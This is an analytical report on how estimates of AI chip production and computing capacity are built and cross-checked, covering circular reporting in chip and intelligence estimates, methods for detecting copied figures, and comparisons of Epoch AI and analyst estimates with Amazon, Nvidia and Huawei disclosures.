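Besides reading earnings reports, outside analysts talk to equipment makers, packaging companies and chip buyers, some of whom have information that Nvidia and TSMC do not publish. For example, TrendForce (2024) summarized a report by the Taiwanese news site MoneyDJ, which cited supply chain sources who knew of TSMC's machine orders for 2026. MoneyDJ gave the same figure for 2024 as the SemiWiki post, 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month, but gave 80,000 for 2025. In an early article on H100 supply, SemiAnalysis announced its own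 packaging and memory estimates for more than a dozen companies. Those estimates took real work, but the same firm is also the source of many of the price estimates.

Forecasters who make separate enquiries can still make the same error if they all lack the same information. In late 2024, *Commercial Times* forecast 90,000 wafers a month for 2026, SEMI VISION 90,000 to 110,000, and MoneyDJ around 100,000 to 120,000. In June 2026, TrendForce (2026) relayed a new estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 from *Economic Daily News*. The three earlier forecasts now look too low, probably because nobody foresaw how fast TSMC would expand.

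Analysts can also share a bias because they ask about bookings instead of production. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Capacity Will Continuously Adjust to Meet Actual Demand* (2025) attributes a change in TSMC's plans to customers' earlier overbooking. Estimates based on bookings would all have been too high before the correction, even if each analyst had spoken to different people.

Auditors check TSMC's revenue, which is another reason for confidence, but they don't check the steps analysts take to convert revenue into wafers. TrendForce (2025) reported TSMC's estimate that advanced packaging made up about 8% of the company's 2024 revenue. To turn this into CoWoS wafers, an analyst has to remove other kinds of packaging and choose a price per wafer. Epoch uses $12,000 for the older version of CoWoS and $17,000 for the version in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the estimated number of wafers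 depends heavily on the mix of the two.

Physical limits are a stronger check. Epoch puts the four designers' use in 2025 at 87% of CoWoS supply and 90% of HBM supply. If the supply figures are right, true use could be at most 15% higher than estimated for CoWoS and 11% higher for HBM. The packaging limit is somewhat soft because TSMC is not the only supplier. Weng, in *Global CoWoS and CoWoS-like packaging capacity demand to surge 113% on year*, expected the packaging companies Amkor and ASE to reach a combined 17,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, compared with more than 65,000 at TSMC.

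Physical limits alone cannot show that Epoch has counted too many chips. But TSMC's chief executive repeatedly said CoWoS was sold out through 2025. If the four designers had actually used only 75% of supply, other customers would have had to take most of the remaining 25%. The SemiWiki post assigns 6% to Intel, Xilinx and "others", and 8% to Marvell, which also works on Amazon's chips. Epoch's residual of 13% fits these figures much better than 25% would.

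Disagreement is also evidence that analysts work separately. If JP Morgan had taken its numbers from the same source as Epoch, it probably would not have put Broadcom's 2024 wafers so much higher. The gap shows that each estimate has its own errors, but the two may also share errors that push both in the same direction.

Forecasts made before a company's disclosure are especially informative because nobody can have calibrated them to it. For example, Morgan Stanley's packaging-based forecast for 2025 was 1.1 million Trainium2 chips. SemiAnalysis's production chart implied that about 80% of all Trainium2 chips made through 2025 were made that year. Combined with Morgan Stanley's forecast, that would make the total 1.4 million. A year after the forecast, Amazon disclosed just over 1.4 million.

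JP Morgan made a similar forecast for Nvidia in 2023. According to TrendForce, the bank expected TSMC's packaging expansion to supply 4.1 to 4.2 million H100s in 2024. Epoch's sales data for that year include 2.67 million H100s and H200s, or 3.83 million chips if H20s and B200s are counted too. The larger total is about 8% below the middle of the forecast, so the size of the disagreement depends on whether the bank meant the H100 alone or all of Nvidia's advanced chips. For 2023, the bank expected 1.8 to 1.9 million H100s, about twice Epoch's 889,000, though Epoch counts the A100 and the versions for China separately.

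### Counting chips from data centers

A more separate route would start from the buildings that house the chips. Satellite images show how large a data center is and how much cooling equipment it has, and permits and utility records can show how much power it may draw. The analyst then calculates

*number of chips = power of the site ÷ power per chip, including servers and cooling*

For example, a site that draws 140 megawatts would hold 100,000 chips if each needed 1.4 kilowatts. This calculation doesn't use Nvidia's revenue, the price of an H100 or TSMC's capacity.

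The method still shares inputs with the others. The power per chip comes largely from the designer's specifications. The analyst also has to know which chips are in the building, and that information usually comes from the building's owner or from the same research firms that estimate prices. When Epoch AI used two data centers to estimate the total number of Trainium2 chips, it relied partly on Amazon's statements and on SemiAnalysis's estimate that 15% of Anthropic's Trainium capacity was older than these sites. The central estimate was 1.9 million chips, and Amazon's figure of 1.4 million was near the lower end of the interval.

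Epoch's 90% interval for a single site typically extends by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. Much of this error would average out over many sites. With 60 sites of equal size and independent errors, the 90% interval for the total would have a half-width of about 7%. Adding an error in the assumed power per chip, shared by all sites and with a half-width of 10%, would raise that to about 12%.

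Coverage is a greater obstacle. The 60 or so large data centers in Epoch's data account for only about 27% of the world's AI computing power. That percentage presumably comes from comparing these sites with the estimate based on chip sales, so dividing their computing power by 0.27 would just return that estimate. A separate world total would require power data for the smaller sites too, or at least for a random sample of them.

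## Circular reporting in chip and intelligence estimates

In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Huawei planned to make 400,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. By February 26, the same figure had appeared in TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), on the hardware site TechPowerUp (2025), in an article by Tsai and Li for the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, and in The Manila Times (2025), which ran the DigiTimes text. All five publications gave the same figure, but the other four depended on the *Financial Times* story.

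Circular reporting occurs when one report reaches a reader by several routes and the reader counts it as several confirmations. Sometimes the report returns to the organization that issued it, as when an agency passes a report to a partner and later takes the partner's version as support for its own.

To an outsider, replication can look the same as circular reporting. If a second newspaper had called its own contacts at SMIC, the Chinese company that makes chips for Huawei, and also arrived at 400,000, its figure would have been new evidence.

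In a citation cascade, each author states a claim with more certainty than the source they cite. Wccftech's *Mizuho* reports that the bank Mizuho estimated 2025 Ascend sales "potentially at 700k+ units", but the article's headline said Huawei would "likely" sell over 700,000. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield* (2025), which cites Wccftech, dropped the "likely" from its headline. Neither change reflected new information about Huawei's production.

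### Why a copy adds no evidence

Bayes' rule describes how much a report should change a reader's mind:

*odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)*

The fraction in parentheses is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader gives even odds that Huawei will make more than 300,000 Ascends, and a newspaper is four times more likely to report this if it is true than if it is false. After one report the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. After five independent reports of the same quality they are 4⁵ to 1, or 99.9%.

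For a second report, the reader has to calculate both chances given that the first one already exists. A website that simply repeats the newspaper would do so whether or not the newspaper was right, so

*P(copy | original, claim true) ÷ P(copy | original, claim false) = 1*

For a reader who already knows the original report, a copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, so five copies leave the odds at 4 to 1. For a reader who has not seen the original, a copy is evidence that it exists. The ratio can also exceed 1 if the copier does some checking, for instance by calling the manufacturer and dropping the story if the manufacturer denies the number.

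Repeated reports of the same figure also distort averages. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000. The average of that figure and the *Financial Times* plan is about 600,000. An analyst who gave equal weight to the newspaper, each of the four pages that repeated its figure, and SemiAnalysis would get an average of about 470,000.

### Curveball and the Niger documents

Intelligence agencies have the same problem, and three official inquiries documented it after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. "Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. The Germans passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). According to the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the DIA sent out almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001.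 The commission concluded that virtually all US information on the mobile factories came from this one man, and that he was a fabricator. It also criticized senior officials' daily intelligence briefings for repeating information in a way that made a few sources look like many.

When Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile factories to the United Nations in February 2003, he cited four human sources, including Curveball. One of the other three was a defector whom the DIA had labeled a fabricator in May 2002. The agency had not withdrawn his reports, so other analysts went on using them. Curveball's statements also reached Britain through the Germans. Britain's Butler Review, published as *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), found that an allied service's reports on biological agents were seriously flawed. Agreement between Washington and London therefore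 added very little evidence that the factories existed.

The second case concerns a claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. A foreign intelligence service sent the United States three reports on this between October 2001 and March 2002. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents that described such a deal, and in November a French official said that France also believed Iraq had tried to make one. The International Atomic Energy Agency found in March 2003 that the documents were forgeries, and the CIA later concluded that the three reports were based on them. The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2004), in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*, reported that the French assessment was based on the same documents, so all of this evidence came from one set of forgeries.

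The British part of the Niger case is less clear. The Butler Review found that Britain had intelligence from several different sources, that it did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment, and that the claim was well-founded. If so, the British judgment separately confirmed that Iraq had sought uranium. Outsiders cannot test this because the British sources remain secret.

The WMD Commission recommended that finished intelligence reports carry citations, so that readers could check individual statements. The Butler Review recommended that Britain's foreign intelligence service put enough staff and money into validating its human sources. Citations would have shown readers that 100 reports came from one man, but only validating him as a source could have shown that he was lying.

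### A citation cascade in medicine

Scientists publish their citations, which makes cascades easier to measure. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), a study by the neurologist Steven Greenberg in the medical journal *BMJ*, traces the belief that in the muscle disease inclusion body myositis, patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and are damaged by it. Greenberg collected all the English-language papers in the PubMed database on this belief and mapped how they cited one another.

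The network had 242 papers, 675 citations and 220,553 supportive citation paths, which are chains in which one paper cites another, which cites a third, and so on. Paths multiply quickly. If a review cites ten papers that each cite the same five experiments, 50 paths lead from the review to only five experiments.

Of the ten early papers with original data, four supported the belief and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers, all from the same laboratory, received 94% of the citations to the ten. Many later papers repeated the belief without adding data, and some stated a cited paper's hypothesis as fact. Greenberg found the same distortions in successful applications for government research grants.

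Greenberg studied a single belief, which he chose because he knew the field, so his study can't show how common such cascades are. It also doesn't settle whether the belief is true. It does show how to check what supports a claim, by setting aside the papers that only cite others and counting the ones with data.

### Huawei's Ascend output

Published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to just over 800,000 chips. Huawei sold mainly two models, the 910B and the newer 910C, which combines two dies of the kind used in the 910B. The *Financial Times*, Mizuho, SemiAnalysis, the US Commerce Department, Bloomberg, the *Wall Street Journal* and the research firm Bernstein have published estimates.

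| Publisher | Figure for 2025 | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | at most 200,000 | Production capacity, all Ascends | Government assessment |
| Bloomberg | about 300,000 | 910Cs only | Unnamed people |
| *Financial Times* | 400,000 | Planned production: 300,000 910Bs and 100,000 910Cs | Unnamed people |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 350,000 of each model | Analysts' estimate |
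| Mizuho | over 700,000 | All 910-series chips | Analysts' estimate |
| *Wall Street Journal* | over 800,000 | Deliveries of 910Bs and 910Cs | Unnamed people |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | Shipments: 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs | Model of die and memory supply |

Many more web pages carry these estimates than the table has rows, because some pages repeat another outlet's reporting. TrendForce relayed the *Wall Street Journal* figure in spring 2025, and Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* is a Bloomberg story. Even the seven publishers in the table may not have seven independent sources. Three are news organizations that relied on unnamed people, some of whom may have been the same people or may have described the same internal Huawei plan at different times of the year.

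Some of the estimates differ in scope. Bloomberg's figure leaves out the 910B. Bloomberg also reported that Huawei would have up to 1 million dies in 2025, including inventory. At two dies each, 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 of them, and the remaining 400,000 would be enough for the same number of 910Bs, at one die each. That makes up to 700,000 chips, the same total as Bernstein's, but a reader who mistook dies for chips would get 1 million.

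The Commerce Department's figure comes from congressional testimony in June 2025. According to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, a Reuters story, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that Ascend "production capacity" would be "at or below 200,000". Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) presented this upper limit as a prediction that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000. The figure's scope was unclear even at the hearing. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports that Representative Bill Huizenga asked whether an earlier statement of the same number referred to Huawei's chips or all Chinese AI chips, and Kessler said Huawei's.

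Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Huawei had obtained dies from TSMC through a shell company, in violation of export controls. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts this stock at 2.9 million dies, more than the roughly 2 million needed for all the Ascend chips that SemiAnalysis counts in 2024 and 2025 combined. Leaving out chips with TSMC dies could therefore greatly lower the department's total.

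But scope probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the SemiAnalysis article with the 805,000 figure, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected SMIC alone to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs. They thought a shortage of memory limited output. If Kessler meant SMIC's capacity, the government and SemiAnalysis disagreed by a factor of seven. If he meant chips that also used Chinese memory, the true number would have been close to zero, because Chinese companies had hardly shipped any HBM.

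Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis also disagree about the number of 910Cs. Both published estimates in September 2025, and SemiAnalysis's is more than twice as high. Confusing dies with chips would produce an error of about this size, but there is no sign that either did so. Epoch AI follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed, and uses about 600,000 910Cs and 200,000 910Bs. This gives 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. With Bloomberg's 300,000 910Cs, the total would be about 300,000 H100e, far below the interval. The interval therefore mostly reflects uncertainty within one account of Huawei's production, and much less the uncertainty about which account is right.

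Estimates of computing power depend as much on the mix of chip models as on the total number of chips. SemiAnalysis counts 15% more chips than Bernstein, but at Epoch's conversion rates (about 0.35 H100e for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C) its figures imply 42% more computing power. Its estimate has twice as many chips as the *Financial Times* plan and three times the computing power.

The *Financial Times* has the lowest estimate for 2024, with 200,000 910Bs and no 910Cs. Epoch AI lists estimates of about 400,000 910Bs from the Chinese news site 36kr and 450,000 each from Bernstein and SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis also counts about 50,000 910Cs. Differences in scope may again explain the gap. The newspaper's story was about the share of working chips on SMIC's production line, so its sources may have left out chips with TSMC dies, which SemiAnalysis says kept Huawei supplied that year.

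Relaying estimates can also hide their range. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls 800,000 chips in 2025 "double the highest public estimates", which implies a maximum of 400,000, the total in the *Financial Times* plan. But the *Wall Street Journal* had already published a figure above 800,000 by the time the Council's article was written, since the article mentions a roadmap that Huawei presented months after that figure appeared, in September 2025.

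A similar problem affects Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Epoch notes that this closely matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expects to ship. Half of Epoch's total is 750,000 chips of the new 950PR model, a number it credits to Tom's Hardware. The same number appears in *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders*, a Reuters story in which two unnamed people describe Huawei's plans. If Tom's Hardware got the number from Reuters, then half of Epoch's estimate and all of the *Journal*'s figure reflect Huawei's plans, and the match tests only the other half of the estimate, which Epoch calculated from memory supply.

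### The spread of the 15 million figure

Epoch's figure of more than 15 million H100e is easier to trace, because nearly everyone who repeats it names Epoch. Epoch AI published it in January 2026 with its chip sales database. The Decoder reported it, and Aigazine's *Global AI compute capacity hits 15 million H100-equivalent chips* summarized it. Later that month, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) repeated two related Epoch results, growth of 3.3-fold a year and an Nvidia share above 60%. None of these pages adds evidence about the number of chips. They also don't change when Epoch updates its figure, so they still give 15 million, although Epoch's methodology now gives about 20 million through 2025.

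Naming the source doesn't prevent mistakes. In June 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Compute Is Doubling Every 7 Months* attributed the growth rate to a June update of Epoch's databases on data centers and GPU clusters. It warned that the data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's computing power, and concluded that the true total must be larger than Epoch's numbers show and less dominated by Nvidia. A shorter brief on the same site has the same warning.

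The warning belongs to another dataset, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, which carries a notice that it covers an estimated 10–20% of global GPU cluster performance as of March 2025. Epoch has since retired that dataset. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the growth rate comes from chip sales. Epoch estimates that the sales database leaves out less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. The date is also wrong, since a list of publications by Epoch AI dates the 7-month result to January 9. These errors could have happened because nobody had retrieved the address of the specific database publication, as the brief's verification note records.

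A misplaced caveat can make another error look confirmed. If 15 million H100e were only 10% to 20% of the world total, that total would be 75 to 150 million. The chart site Voronoi credits Epoch with a figure of 79 million H100 equivalents for ten countries, which falls within that range. But Voronoi counts 496 clusters, so its figure probably comes from the GPU Clusters dataset, which includes planned systems. If so, both numbers come from misreading the same dataset. The 75 to 150 million range applies the dataset's 10% to 20% caveat to a different estimate, and the 79 million figure includes clusters that don't exist yet.

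### How to detect copying

The simplest test for copying is to compare publication dates, because a copy can't be older than its original. The *Wall Street Journal* published its figure for Huawei more than four months before SemiAnalysis published its figure of 805,000. The newspaper therefore can't have taken its number from that SemiAnalysis article, though SemiAnalysis may have known the newspaper's number. Dates alone can't prove that the later publication copied the earlier one, or reveal whether both used the same unpublished source.

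Matching estimates are stronger evidence of a shared source if the number is unusual. Notebookcheck says Huawei was expected to make 653,000 910Cs, the same number SemiAnalysis gives. If an independent estimate were equally likely to be any multiple of 1,000 between 500,000 and 900,000, the chance of a match would be about 1 in 400. Matching round numbers are much weaker evidence. Bernstein and SemiAnalysis both have 450,000 910Bs for 2024, but analysts who round to the nearest 50,000 have perhaps six plausible values, so they would often agree by chance. SemiAnalysis also seems to have revised its number. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei already has a new chip to rival Nvidia's AI GPUs* reports an earlier forecast of about 550,000 by the firm's founder, Dylan Patel.

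Three unrelated figures in the Huawei reports are all 200,000. They are the *Financial Times* figure for 910Bs in 2024, the Commerce Department's upper bound for all Ascends in 2025, and the Bloomberg story's figure for 910Cs that Huawei offered to outside customers in 2025.

Shared mistakes are the strongest sign of copying. TechPowerUp misprinted the planned number of 910Cs as "100,00". A site that repeated the misprint would almost certainly have copied it from TechPowerUp, while a site with the correct 100,000 could have taken it from the newspaper or from any site that relayed the newspaper's figure.

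Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava turned this intuition into a formula in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), a paper on combining databases that disagree. They consider two sources that list values for the same items. Each source gets an item wrong with probability *ε* when it works independently, and there are *n* equally likely wrong values. If one source copies from the other, it does so for a fraction *c* of the items. Independent sources then share a true value with probability (1 − *ε*)² and a false one with probability *ε*²/*n*. Comparing these with the probabilities under copying gives the likelihood ratios:

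*shared true value: c ÷ (1 − ε) + 1 − c*

*shared false value: c × n ÷ ε + 1 − c*

*different values: 1 − c*

Suppose sources have an error rate of 20%, each item has ten possible wrong values, and a copier copies 80% of its items. Compared with two independent sources, a copier and its source are then 1.2 times as likely to share the true value, 40 times as likely to share a false one, and 0.2 times as likely to differ. One shared false value is therefore as strong a sign of copying as about twenty shared true ones. Accurate sources agree on true values even without copying, because each item has only one, while independent errors are usually scattered.

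To use the formula, an analyst has to know which values are false. The paper's algorithm starts with a guess, then repeatedly estimates which values are true, how accurate each source is and who copies from whom. The paper reports a test on the author lists of books in online bookstores, where many sellers list the same books. Chip estimates offer far fewer items to compare, and the true value often remains unknown for years. An analyst can still use mistakes made in relaying a source, because the original text shows what the number meant.

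SemiAnalysis projected a total of 805,000 Ascend chips of all models for 2025, as The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* correctly reports. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* instead presents the figure as 910C manufacturing capacity that Huawei could not use because it lacked memory. Wccftech makes the same mistake. One site may have copied the other, or both may have copied a third.

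But the formula assumes that all wrong values are equally likely, and this one had an obvious cause. Patel and colleagues wrote that China could "easily make more than 805k" Ascends but lacked the memory, and a hurried reader could easily mistake 805,000 for the capacity. When many people would make the same error, *n* is effectively small. With *n* = 1, the ratio for a shared false value in the example falls from 40 to 4.

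TrendForce took the claim that SMIC made the dies in Huawei's 910C from Wccftech and Tom's Hardware, and Tsai and Li also state it, but a teardown cited by Epoch AI found dies made by TSMC. Several writers could have made this mistake independently, because US sanctions were supposed to have cut Huawei off from TSMC, which made SMIC the natural guess.

### AI-written summaries

AI systems that search the web and summarize what they find now also spread copied reports. For the *Columbia Journalism Review* study *AI Search Has A Citation Problem* (2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar gave eight such tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address of the original. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. They sometimes linked to a syndicated or copied version instead of the original, the same error that leads people to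 count one report as two.

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated about 3,000 of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers. An AI summary of the Ascend reports could have the same flaw if it cited TrendForce, TechPowerUp and DigiTimes for the 400,000 figure and left out the *Financial Times*.

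Summaries can also make a claim sound more certain than its source, as the headlines did with Mizuho's estimate. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). When compared with summaries written by people, the AI summaries were nearly five times as likely to generalize more broadly than the original. The equivalent in a chip estimate would be dropping the interval or changing "at or below 200,000" to "200,000".

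These studies tested systems from 2025 or earlier, and newer systems may well make fewer such errors. Better summaries would preserve caveats and uncertainty intervals, but a system would also have to trace each page to its original source to notice that five accurate pages about Huawei all rely on the same report.

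## How past estimates compared with later company disclosures

When a chip company publishes a unit count, analysts can check their earlier estimates against it. This can reveal an error shared by all the estimates that comparing them with one another would miss. But companies have published few such counts, and only some of those counts allow a fair test.

### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, the analyst has to finalize the estimate before the company publishes its figure. Someone who already knows the figure will tend to choose inputs that reproduce it, because inputs that give a different result look like mistakes. A dated public record, such as an old data table or a changelog, shows which number came first.

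The estimate and the disclosure also have to cover the same chip models, countries and period, and count chips at the same stage between factory and data center. For example, Nvidia's count of Hopper chips excludes China, so a fair comparison has to leave out the H20 and H800, which were made for the Chinese market.

Rounding limits how precise the test can be. A stated figure of "4 million" could mean 3.5 to 4.5 million if the company rounded to the nearest million, or 4 to 5 million if it rounded down. Epoch AI thinks the CEO of a public company would most likely round sales figures down.

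The table compares the main estimates with company figures. Positive differences mean that the estimate was too high.

| Quantity | Estimate | Company figure | Difference | Estimate came first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2, through 2025 | 2.5 million (Epoch AI, January 2026) | 1.4 million | +79% | Yes |
| Trainium2, through 2025 | 1.9 million (Epoch AI's later model) | 1.4 million | +36% | No |
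| Trainium2, 2025 only | 1.1 million (Morgan Stanley) | about 1.1 million, inferred | about 0% | Yes |
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025 | 4.3 million (Epoch AI) | 4 million | +8% | No |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million (Epoch AI) | 3 million | -15% | No |
| Hopper and Blackwell, chips | 6.84 million | 7 million | -2% | No |
| Hopper and Blackwell, H100e | 10.65 million | 11.5 million | -7% | No |
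| Cambricon Siyuan 590, 2024 | 25,000–26,000 (outside analysts) | about 25,000, inferred | 0% to +4% | Probably |

### Amazon's Trainium2

Amazon had published partial figures before Epoch made its first estimate. Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* reported in October 2025 that Project Rainier, a cluster Amazon built for Anthropic, was running on 500,000 Trainium2 chips and would have more than 1 million by the end of the year. In December, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said over 1 million chips were in production, according to iTiger's *Amazon CEO Reveals Over 1 Million Trainium Chips in Production*. Neither statement gave a total for Trainium2 deliveries.

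In the table Epoch AI generated in late January 2026, the Trainium2 entries add up to 500,000 chips for 2024 and 2 million for 2025. The entries have no uncertainty intervals, but Epoch wrote in a note beside them that it was "relatively confident" the total exceeded 2 million. On February 5, Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million chips.

The note allows a rough reconstruction of the missing interval. If "relatively confident" meant an 80% probability and the estimate was log-normal with a median of 2.5 million, the probability of a total of 1.4 million or less would be about 1.4%. If the phrase meant only 70%, that probability would be 9%.

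Epoch based the January estimate on evidence about Project Rainier. Its later model, described earlier, has about 714,000 chips at the site in Indiana and 320,000 at the one in Mississippi, or 1.03 million together. To get a total for all Trainium2 chips, an analyst has to divide by the two sites' share. If the site count is right, each total implies a different share:

| Total Trainium2 chips | Share at the two sites | Chips elsewhere |
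|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million (January estimate) | 41% | 1.47 million |
| 1.9 million (later model) | 54% | 0.87 million |
| 1.4 million (Amazon) | 74% | 0.37 million |

On these assumptions, the January estimate had four times too many chips outside the two sites. Epoch may also have counted too many chips at the sites. The middle values of the shares in its later model would put only about 800,000 of Amazon's 1.4 million chips there. Amazon says that Anthropic's Claude models run on more than 1 million Trainium2 chips. If both figures refer to about the same date, Anthropic used at least 71% of the total, which is within Epoch's range of 60% to 90%. So the disclosure shows that the inputs can't all have been right, but not which were wrong.

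An error in the share affects every chip at both sites, so adding more sites would not average it out. A second assessment of the buildings would not have revealed it either. SemiAnalysis, which also uses satellite images, expected just under a million Trainium2 chips at the largest campus. Epoch also relied on SemiAnalysis for much of its evidence on customer shares, including the report that Anthropic was the only large outside user. Everyone estimating how full the sites were drew on Amazon's announcements about Project Rainier.

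Epoch AI's later model has an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million, which contains Amazon's figure. Epoch published the model after the disclosure, so this isn't a successful forecast. In January, Epoch had estimated 2.5 million from the same evidence. With its typical factor of 1.5 in either direction, a January interval would have run from 1.7 to 3.8 million and excluded Amazon's figure. Epoch presents the model as an illustration of what the other evidence implies, reports its original estimate, and now relies mainly on Amazon's number.

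The disclosure is somewhat ambiguous. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the count seems to date from early February instead of the end of December. Epoch suggests an error of perhaps 10%, which would put the true total at 1.54 million at most. gentic.news' *AWS Commits 2 Gigawatts of Trainium Capacity to OpenAI* describes the 1.4 million as "Trainium chips" without specifying a generation. If Amazon's figure included other generations, the number of Trainium2 chips would be lower still and the January error larger.

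Epoch AI changed its estimate to 1.4 million on March 23. The correction removed about 740,000 H100e, or 5% of the 15 million that Epoch had announced as the world total.

### Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips

Jensen Huang disclosed in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October. Epoch's database went online a few months later, so its Nvidia figures were not forecasts of this disclosure. Its Blackwell figure is still a fairly useful test because Epoch did not adjust it to close the 15% gap with Huang's figure.

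The estimate counts 300,000 too many Hoppers and 460,000 too few Blackwells. These errors partly offset each other, so the total is 160,000 chips too low. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, the missing chips are worth 1.15 million H100e. The extra Hoppers offset only 300,000 of that, so total computing power is 850,000 H100e too low.

Epoch AI overestimated Hopper sales and underestimated Blackwell sales, which suggests that it assigned too much revenue to the older generation. At roughly $29,000 per chip, 300,000 Hoppers represent about $9 billion. Moving that revenue to Blackwell, at an average price of about $39,000, would add 220,000 chips and close about half of the Blackwell gap. Epoch AI also says that its Blackwell prices may be too high, or that cheaper versions may have sold better than it assumed. An average price 8% too high would explain the other half.

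Whether Nvidia's figures fall within Epoch AI's uncertainty depends on how correlated the uncertainties in the quarterly estimates are. The intervals below come from adding up the quarterly entries in Epoch's January table.

| Generation | Interval if quarters are independent | Interval if errors are fully shared | Nvidia's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.1–4.6 million | 3.6–5.1 million | 4 million |
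| Blackwell | 2.4–2.7 million | 2.2–2.97 million | 3 million |

If Nvidia's figures are exact, both fall outside the estimated intervals when errors are assumed to be independent across quarters. Assuming fully shared errors widens the intervals, which puts the Hopper figure well inside its interval and the Blackwell figure just outside. The wider intervals are probably more accurate because quarters of the same year share a price range.

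Huang's slide gave a figure of 6 million Blackwell "GPUs", but according to the small print, each Blackwell chip contains two GPUs. Nvidia was counting the two dies in each package separately, so a server rack with 72 Blackwell chips would count as 144 GPUs. Anyone who mistook the 6 million for packages would calculate 19 million H100e for the two generations instead of 11.5 million, and would conclude that Epoch had missed more than half of all Blackwells.

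Each Blackwell chip contains two dies, so rounding to the nearest million dies is the same as rounding to the nearest half million chips. If Nvidia rounded its figure this way, the number of Blackwell chips was between 2.75 and 3.25 million. Epoch's estimate of 2.54 million is below that range, so ordinary rounding does not explain the gap.

### Adjusting prices to fit the disclosure

In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed a bug that had inflated its Nvidia prices. Its chip count then rose, apparently to more H100s and H200s than Nvidia had disclosed. Epoch raised its price assumptions slightly, and the cumulative count ended up almost where it had been before the fix.

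It was reasonable for Epoch to adjust its Hopper prices using Nvidia's unit count, because a company's own count is better evidence than scattered press reports about prices. If Epoch had used SemiAnalysis's price of $24,000 for both years, it would have counted about 4.8 million Hoppers, 20% more than Nvidia disclosed. But Epoch's estimate now agrees with Nvidia's count to within 8% mostly because of the adjustment, so the count can't be used to test the new prices.

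The disclosure also does not show whether price was the input that needed changing. Epoch estimates Hopper revenue outside China at about $126 billion, while Huang spoke of $100 billion. Dividing $126 billion by 4 million chips gives $31,500 per chip, well above most reported prices. Dividing it by Huang's implied price of $25,000 gives 5 million chips. Either the average price was higher than reported or some of the $126 billion came from other products, such as complete servers or L40 chips. Epoch doubts that the L40 could account for close to $20 billion, since one analyst forecast only $2–3 billion of L40 sales in 2023.

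If the revenue figure was too high and Epoch raised the price to compensate, the Hopper count may be right even though both inputs are wrong. An analyst who used only one of those inputs would then get a wrong result, for example when multiplying a separate chip count by the price to estimate what a company spent.

### Google's TPUs

There is no company figure to compare with Epoch AI's TPU estimates, but Epoch revised them on January 29, 2026, after feedback from experts. It assumed faster transitions to new TPU generations and somewhat lower profit margins for Broadcom. These changes raised the estimated number of TPUs by about 5%, their total cost by about 3%, and their computing power by 36%.

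The mix of chip generations explains the difference. At Epoch's median prices, $1 billion buys either 370,000 TPU v5e chips, which provide 73,000 H100e of computing power, or 246,000 of the newer v6e chips, which provide 229,000 H100e. Moving revenue from v5e to v6e therefore lowers the unit count but roughly triples the computing power per dollar. The change in margins raised the unit count. Lowering the middle of the margin range from 60% to 57.5% makes each chip about 6% cheaper, so the same revenue corresponds to about 6% more chips.

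The TPU entries in the January table, which appear to include the revision, add up to 3.1 million H100e. If their errors are treated as independent, the interval for the total is 2.8 to 3.4 million. The total before the revision would have been about 2.3 million, far below this range. If the errors are fully shared, the interval is 2.2 to 4.1 million, which just includes the old total. The wider interval better shows how far such a revision can move the total, because a wrong assumption about how quickly Google changes TPU generations affects many entries at once.

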